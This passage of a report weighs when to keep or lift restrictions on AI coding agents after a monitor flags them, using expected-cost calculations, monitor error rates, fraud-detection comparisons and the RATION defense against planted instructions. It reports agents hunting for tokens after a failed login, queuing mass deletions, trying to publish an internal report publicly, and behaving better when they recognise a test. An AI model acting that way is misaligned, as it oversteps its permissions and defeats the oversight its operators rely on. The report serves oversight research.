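The restriction should cover every copy of the agent only if the cause is in the weights, because then even copies that have never been flagged are equally suspect.

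A model update changes the weights, so it may remove the problem. Feng and colleagues compared Claude Opus 4.6 with Opus 4.8 on 719 combinations of task and agent software that both models could handle. Opus 4.6 caused harm in at least one of four runs on 403 of them. Opus 4.8 caused no harm on 227 of those (56%) but still caused harm on the other 176. It also caused harm on seven combinations where Opus 4.6 had not.

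Automatically lifting every restriction after the update would have been wrong 44% of the time, while keeping them all would have restricted an agent that showed no further harm in more than half the cases. A company would do much better to rerun the flagged task with the new model.

The old model's logs can't replace that test. When Zhao and colleagues gave a new model the same starting points as 99 recorded runs, it didn't take the same course in any of them. The company also needs to record exactly which version raised the flag, because a supplier can change a model without changing its name.

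### Finding the cause of the overnight search

The company could look for the cause with test runs like those described earlier, using worthless tokens. Its software could start them soon after 22:00 and change one thing at a time:

- Start fresh runs of the same job. If they search for tokens too, the original run's memory probably wasn't the main cause.
- Remove a suspicious file. If the searches stop, the file may contain a planted instruction or something that misled the agent.
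- Tell the agent to report failed logins and move on. If the searches stop, better instructions may be enough.
- Give the agent a different obstacle in an unrelated project. If it breaks the rules there as well, the company should consider restricting other jobs that use the model.

Each version needs several runs because an agent can be safe in one attempt and unsafe in the next. The tests could still start automatically at night and finish before a one-hour hold ended.

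The main weakness is that the agent may recognize that it is being tested. Feng and colleagues warn that this can bias results in either direction. The agent may take more risks if it thinks the test measures performance, or become overcautious if it thinks the test measures safety.

Zhao and colleagues found direct evidence that agents behave differently when they know about a monitor. Agents that were told a monitor could stop them gave up on 181 of 400 tasks, more than expected from records of agents that weren't told. The number of abandoned tasks measures the agents' caution rather than the harm they caused.

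Good behavior in tests is therefore weaker evidence than good behavior in real work. Suppose a bad agent cheats 62.8% of the time in real work, as in the earlier calculation, but recognizes 80% of tests and behaves well in those. It would cheat in only about 12.6% of tests, so it would take 35 clean tests instead of 5 to offset one instance of cheating in real work. If the agent recognized every test, no number of clean tests would be enough.

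A search for tokens during a test is more informative, although the agent might have behaved differently if it had thought the tokens were real. For the overnight job, a set of clean test runs could justify letting a new run use the project's own login under supervision, but would be a poor reason to give it credentials the job doesn't need.

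## What a wrongly kept or wrongly lifted restriction costs

Tests on copies of the overnight agent can show that another search for tokens is unlikely, but they can't rule it out. Someone still has to decide how much risk to accept, and that depends on how bad each mistake would be. The agent may delete a database if the company lifts the restriction too early, while a harmless agent misses its deadline if the restriction stays too long. Two companies can agree that the chance of harm is 1% an hour and both be right to make opposite decisions, if a deleted database would be worse for one and a missed deadline worse for the other.

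### When to lift a restriction

Suppose a restriction would prevent a certain harm. Let $q$ be the chance per hour that the agent would cause the harm without the restriction, $L$ the loss if it did, and $c$ the hourly cost of restricting the agent. Each hour of restriction saves $qL$ on average and costs $c$, so the restriction is worth keeping while

$$qL > c \quad\Leftrightarrow\quad q > \frac{c}{L}$$

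If the harm would cost the company $50,000 and the restriction costs it $200 an hour, the company should lift the restriction once the chance of harm falls below 0.4% an hour.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that whatever caused the overnight agent's search is still present and, if it is, a 20% chance that the agent will cause the loss by 06:00. The chance of harm is then 4% over eight hours, or 0.5% an hour. The expected loss is $250 an hour, so the company should keep the restriction. If a scan of the agent's files then lowered the first probability to 10%, the expected loss would fall to $125 an hour and the company should lift the restriction.

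The chance of harm should include only harm that the monitor would miss, because the monitor keeps working after the restriction ends. A company with a better monitor can therefore lift restrictions on its agents sooner. If the restriction would prevent only half of the harm, the threshold doubles to 0.8%.

Chad Kunsman, an engineer who works on cloud systems at the software company Gusto, uses an informal version of this rule. Kunsman weighs the time saved against the mistakes an agent could make and "how catastrophic that would be" (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). For work on live infrastructure, Kunsman turns auto mode off and checks each action by hand.

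An average hourly cost can be misleading when there is a deadline. Suppose the overnight job needs three hours of network access, and missing the deadline would cost $1,600. Keeping the restriction until 03:00 costs almost nothing, but keeping it any longer costs the full $1,600. The company should therefore spend the five hours before 03:00 gathering evidence. If it has learned nothing by then, lifting the restriction for the three hours of work carries an expected loss of $750, which is less than the cost of missing the deadline. It should lift the restriction, even though the simple hourly rule favors keeping it.

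The loss is usually the hardest number to estimate. In one case Anthropic describes, an agent tried to stop processes across roughly 2,000 groups of running programs and queued deletions that would have shut down training jobs on hundreds of GPUs. The monitor blocked it. If a mistake like that cost $5 million, the threshold would fall from 0.4% an hour to 0.004%.

A company that couldn't survive a loss should also be more cautious than the average suggests. And it should count losses to other people, such as the owners of a system its agent breaks into, even if it never has to pay for them.

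### Why reading can return before deleting

The company can apply the rule to each permission separately. These figures are invented, but the differences between them are realistic:

| Permission | Loss from misuse | Hourly cost of withholding it | Return it when the chance of harm per hour is below |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the project's code | $1,000 | $100 | 10% |
| Edit the project's code | $2,000 | $60 | 3% |
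| Use the project's login | $20,000 | $40 | 0.2% |
| Delete production data | $500,000 | $5 | 0.001% |

A coding agent can do very little without reading code, and reading code rarely does much damage. It seldom needs to delete production data, and deleting it could be disastrous. If an agent has a 1% chance of misusing each permission in the next hour, it should therefore be allowed to read and edit code, but not to log in or delete data.

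The last threshold is too low to reach through good conduct. Showing with 95% confidence that the chance is below 0.001% an hour would take about 300,000 hours, or 34 years, without an incident. Requiring approval for each deletion would be better.

Claude Code already makes a similar distinction. Anthropic lets the agent read and search files without a check by the monitor, because these actions can't change anything. The agent can also edit files inside the project without a check, where people can review and reverse the changes.

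But reading isn't always the safer permission. Once an agent has read a password, nobody can undo that, and Gupta's payments agent got into trouble by reading invoices. Files that contain secrets belong near the bottom of the table.

### Chance times amount in payment fraud

Banks have long had to weigh false alarms against missed fraud, and some have estimated the monetary cost of both. *Solving the "false positives" problem in fraud prediction* (Wedge, Kanter and colleagues, 2017) tested a new fraud model on 1.852 million card transactions from the Spanish bank BBVA.

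They first set the model's threshold on the chance of fraud alone, so that it would catch at least 89% of frauds. They then set a threshold on each transaction's chance of fraud multiplied by its amount, which is the same calculation as $q$ times $L$.

| System | False alarms | Their cost | Missed frauds | Their cost | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BBVA's existing system | 289,124 | €319,422 | 4,741 | €125,138 | €444,560 |
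| New model, chance alone | 53,592 | €39,342 | 5,247 | €638,941 | €678,283 |
| New model, chance times amount | 133,254 | €183,503 | 4,729 | €71,564 | €255,066 |

When the new model flagged transactions based only on their probability of fraud, it raised 81% fewer false alarms than the existing system but cost the bank more, because it missed expensive frauds. Also considering the amount of each transaction more than doubled the model's false alarms but cut its total cost by 62%. A company that judges its agents' monitor by the number of false alarms could therefore choose one that costs more overall.

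In the existing system, a false alarm cost about €1.10 and a missed fraud about €26, but false alarms were so common that they cost more in total. The test used only cards that had been involved in fraud at least once, so false alarms would probably make up an even larger share of the cost in ordinary traffic, where fraud is much rarer.

These figures also count only the bank's costs. Wedge and colleagues assumed that half of the wrongly blocked purchases would never go through on the card, and that the bank would lose a 1.75% fee on each of those. The existing system's wrong blocks cost the bank €0.3 million, which implies that it wrongly blocked about €36.5 million of purchases. Shops and customers bore the rest of the harm, which was surely less than €36.5 million because many customers would have paid another way. Still, a shop would have good reason to want a different threshold from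 the bank's.

Wedge and colleagues also cite a 2015 report in which 26% of shoppers bought less from a shop after it declined their card, and 32% stopped buying there. False alarms can have a similar lasting effect on an agent's users, who may turn the monitor off and so risk the harm it was meant to prevent. Before auto mode became the default, 25% of interactive Claude Code sessions started with permission checks bypassed, according to Anthropic.

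When a bank holds a payment on suspicion of fraud, British law requires it to cover any interest and charges the customer incurs as a result, even if it was right to refuse the payment. HM Treasury's *Explanatory Memorandum to the Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024* (2024) says this should encourage banks to use delays carefully. But the bank doesn't have to compensate a customer who misses a profitable investment while waiting.

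The government expected the law to bring a net benefit of about £115.5 million over ten years. That figure includes the savings from fraud the delays would prevent, but not the inconvenience of delaying legitimate payments. The Regulatory Policy Committee, which reviews such estimates, initially judged the analysis unfit for purpose, partly because it ignored the effects on businesses that make payments. The government then added a discussion of these effects. It also corrected a spreadsheet error, reducing its estimate of annual fraud alerts from 16–27 million to 2.7–16.4 million.

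Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026) covers a wider set of British rules on scams in which victims make the payment themselves. It finds that stronger fraud controls seem to have made some payments harder, but it finds limited evidence of serious wider harm to customers or businesses.

### When to pay for an investigation

Besides keeping or lifting the restriction, the company could pay someone to find out whether the agent is safe.

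Let $p$ be the probability that the cause of the risky action is still present, $H$ the expected loss if it is and the company lifts the restriction, $C$ the cost of keeping the restriction for the rest of the run, and $I$ the cost of an investigation. Assume that the investigator is quick and always right. The company then lifts the restriction if the agent is safe and keeps it otherwise, at an average cost of $I + pC$. This is cheaper than both alternatives when

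$$\frac{I}{H-C} < p < 1-\frac{I}{C}$$

In the overnight example, a 20% chance of a $50,000 loss makes the expected loss from releasing an unsafe agent $10,000. Eight hours of restriction cost $1,600. Suppose an engineer on call charges $300:

| Chance that the cause is still present | Lift now | Keep until morning | Investigate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | $200 | $1,600 | $332 |
| 20% | $2,000 | $1,600 | $620 |
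| 90% | $9,000 | $1,600 | $1,740 |

Investigating has the lowest expected loss when the chance that the agent is unsafe is between about 4% and 81%. Below that range, the agent is probably safe enough to release, and above it, an investigation will probably only confirm that the agent should stay restricted.

Investigating helps only if it detects enough of the unsafe agents. If the investigator detects only 13.6% of them, the share of dangerous commands that Anthropic's testers stopped, then at a 20% chance investigating would cost $2,072 on average, more than either keeping or lifting the restriction. Detecting 80% would lower the cost to $956.

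It also has to happen in time. If the engineer starts at 08:00, the night of restriction has already cost the company the full $1,600.

### How often the monitor is wrong

The monitor's error rates affect both sides of the calculation. False alarms restrict harmless agents, and misses allow harm after release.

In Anthropic's March 2026 tests, the 0.4% false alarm rate came from about 40 wrong blocks among 10,000 real actions in its employees' work with Claude Code. The 17% miss rate came from about 9 misses among 52 real overeager actions. With only 52 examples, the true miss rate could be anywhere from 9% to 30%. It could also be higher, because Anthropic collected the examples from sessions in which an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later, so the test doesn't include overeager actions that nobody noticed.

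The monitor works in two stages. A fast filter checks each action it reviews, and a slower model reconsiders anything the filter would block:

| | Harmless actions blocked | Overeager actions missed |
|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| Both stages | 0.4% | 17% |

Which option is better depends on the cost of each mistake. If one action in 1,000 is dangerous, the filter alone is cheaper only when a miss costs more than about 780 times as much as a false alarm. That threshold is $78 if a false alarm costs ten cents for another attempt, and about $1.2 million if a false alarm costs $1,600 because it stops the overnight job. A company can therefore use a much stricter monitor if each false alarm has only mild consequences.

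The company could also use a gentler restriction, leaving the agent's permissions in place and relying on the strict filter alone until the restriction ends. Dangerous actions are more likely after a flag. If they rise to one in 20, using the filter alone does less expected harm whenever a miss is more than about 15 times as bad as a false alarm. The filter would block about one harmless action in 12, which is annoying but often better than taking away the agent's tools. Claude Code would need a higher limit on total blocks, since a harmless agent would reach the current limit of 20 after about 235 reviewed actions.

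### Stopping at the first block

At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, an agent that takes 500 harmless reviewed actions will get two false blocks on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of at least one false block is about 87%, which is why most of the 50 overnight agents in the earlier example would have stopped by morning.

Only actions the monitor reviews count toward this chance. If the monitor reviews 100 of the agent's 500 actions, because the rest are file reads and edits inside the project, the chance falls to 33%.

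The errors probably aren't independent either. *Pre-Crime for Agents, at the Last Second* (2026) found that flags from its own detector cluster within runs, so a company can't tell from the error rate per action how many runs it would stop. For example, if false blocks came in groups of four, the agent would still average two per 500 actions, but only about 39% of runs would have any.

Vorwerck reports that roughly 10% of Gusto's session transcripts since mid-May 2026 contained a block, so stopping every session at its first block would have interrupted about that share. One Gusto engineer started 2,425 sessions between December and August. At the same rate, about 240 of them would have been stopped. If the engineer spent ten minutes dealing with each, that would come to 40 hours of work.

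Long runs would be blocked more often. If an overnight run is equivalent to ten ordinary sessions, and each session has an independent 10% chance of a block, about 65% of overnight runs would stop before morning. Vorwerck describes an agent at the self-driving company Nuro that ran from 10 p.m. to 5 a.m. and produced three proposed code changes. A false alarm at 10:30 p.m. could have prevented nearly all of that work.

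Vorwerck presents the 10% as evidence that the monitor is "doing real work", but it doesn't measure how many of the blocks were correct. At a false alarm rate of 0.4%, one in ten harmless sessions would contain a block after only 26 reviewed actions. The 10% figure comes from a customer story that Anthropic published to promote auto mode, so it's best treated as a rough estimate of how often blocks happen.

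The monitor has already prevented the blocked action, so the value of stopping the agent depends on what it would do next. Suppose the danger is again a $50,000 loss. If a stop costs $1,600, it is worthwhile only if more than 3.2% of runs with a blocked action would go on to cause that loss. If somebody is at their desk and can restart the agent for $20, the threshold is 0.04%. A company could therefore sensibly stop the agent at the first block during the day, when someone is there to restart it, and let it continue at night.

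*RESCUE* (2026) calculates a similar break-even point for robots. It is the cost saved by stopping failing attempts early, divided by the extra cost of a false alarm, which includes a reset and a new attempt. If the monitor interrupts a larger share than this of the attempts that would have succeeded, the operator would do better never to stop the robot.

Interrupting fewer runs helps, but interrupting even a moderate number can substantially lower the success rate. In *Interactive Monitoring* (2026), a rule that stopped 24% of harmless runs reduced their success rate from 67% to 56%.

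### Loosening the limit after an alert

RATION, the risk-control system from Perplexity and Purdue University, deals with false alarms by interrupting an agent less often as its run continues. It groups past harmless runs by type of task and counts each run's total tool calls, calls that change data or contact someone outside, and tokens (the small pieces of text that a model processes). It then sets a threshold for each count at the 95th percentile of those runs.

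About 5% of similar harmless runs should therefore exceed each threshold. With three thresholds, between 5% and 15% should exceed at least one. When a run exceeds a threshold, the agent has to reconsider, and that threshold rises by half.

Suppose the threshold starts at 20 tool calls and the agent makes 500. RATION would interrupt it eight times, at calls 21, 31, 46, 68, 102, 152, 228 and 342. If the threshold stayed at 20, every call after the 20th would trigger an alert.

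Other rules in RATION never loosen. They include limits in the user's request, such as who may receive an email or how much the agent may spend, and a list of tools that similar tasks have used.

*RATION* compares the system with 13 other defenses against planted instructions. On two of the four sets of tests, the results included:

| Defense | DTap: attacks that succeeded | DTap: tasks completed under attack | AgentDyn: attacks that succeeded | AgentDyn: tasks completed under attack |
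|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38.7% | 65.7% | 53.7% | 55.1% |
| RATION | 16.5% | 69.1% | 1.4% | 57.3% |
| AttriGuard | 26.6% | 58.0% | 1.7% | 35.9% |
| CaMeL | 28.4% | 58.3% | 0.2% | 1.1% |
| Tool Filter | 11.2% | 27.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

AttriGuard blocks actions that seem to depend on instructions in outside text. Tool Filter, which chooses the permitted tools before the agent reads any outside text, stopped every attack in AgentDyn, but the agent also failed every task. None of the 13 defenses had both a lower attack success rate than RATION and a higher completion rate under attack. Without attacks, agents using RATION completed 80.4% of DTap tasks, compared with 80.7% for agents with no defense.

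The AgentDyn results come from an older model, GPT-4.1. The researchers chose it because no attacks on AgentDyn succeeded against GPT-5.4, even without a defense. RATION may therefore help newer models much less against attacks of that kind. On DTap, however, RATION clearly helped GPT-5.4.

Most of the protection came from the rules that never loosen. On AgentDyn, those rules alone reduced successful attacks from 53.7% to 5.9%. Adding the rising thresholds reduced successful attacks further, to 1.4%, but also reduced tasks completed under attack from 63.6% to 57.3%. On the telecom part of DTap, adding the thresholds had no effect on successful attacks and slightly increased the number of completed tasks. These tests compared results with and without the thresholds but didn't vary how fast the thresholds rise, so they can't show whether loosening is better than keeping the thresholds fixed.

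There are good reasons to loosen the restriction. A run may pass the 95th percentile only because its task is longer than usual, and if the agent has already reconsidered, another alert one call later adds almost no information. Frequent alerts would also slow legitimate work.

On the other hand, an alert is evidence of danger. Suppose 1% of runs are hijacked, and a hijacked run is ten times as likely as a harmless one to exceed the threshold. An alert then raises the chance that the run is hijacked to about 9%. Under the expected-cost rule, the company should be more cautious after an alert, but RATION gives the agent more room. RATION also relies on the agent to reconsider, which a hijacked agent may not do.

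Attackers don't seem to have relied much on this weakness. On the telecom tests, the researchers gave an automated attacker a description of RATION and up to 200 attempts per task, which raised the attack success rate from 6.4% to 15.7%. Most of the successful attacks manipulated the descriptions of the agent's tools, and restoring the original descriptions reduced the rate to 1.2%. But an attack that needs only one email never has to exceed a threshold, so these results provide little evidence about attacks that need hundreds of actions.

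A sensible compromise would be to loosen the limits only where one more action can't do much damage. The company could let the thresholds rise for tokens and ordinary file reads but keep a fixed limit on calls that change data or contact outsiders. The agent would need the owner's approval to go past that limit.

### When a restriction prevents a repair

A restriction can also cause harm. Suppose an agent accidentally makes a private file public, and the monitor responds by cutting off its network access. The agent can no longer take the file down. An agent that loses its permissions halfway through moving customer records may leave the database unusable.

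The expected-cost rule can include this. If $q_r$ is the chance per hour of the same loss while the restriction is in place, the restriction is worth keeping only while

$$(q-q_r)L > c$$

If the restriction makes the loss more likely, the left side is negative and the restriction isn't worth keeping in that form.

Suppose each further hour the file stays public costs $1,000. The restriction then costs $1,200 an hour instead of $200, and the threshold for lifting it rises from 0.4% to 2.4%. Once someone else removes the file, the threshold falls back to 0.4%.

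An agent that is trying to fix a problem can easily make it worse. In one incident at Anthropic, an agent's upload of a report to an internal drive failed, so the agent tried to publish the report on a public code-sharing site. A monitor blocked the attempt.

*RATION* also tests how agents recover from ordinary errors, using 12 tasks in which the web page the user asked for was missing. Without a defense, the agents did something unsafe in 83.3% of these runs, mostly by probing other addresses the user hadn't mentioned. The best of the other defenses reduced this to 25%, and RATION reduced it to zero. The overnight agent's search for tokens after a failed login is the same kind of behavior.

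The company should therefore allow a specific repair without lifting the whole restriction. It could let the agent take down the one file, or have trusted software restore the database from a backup. It should copy the logs and affected files before either repair, because a repair can destroy evidence an investigator will need. If the overnight agent had been halfway through moving records at 22:00, the safest choice might be to let it undo that one change under close supervision and restrict it immediately after.
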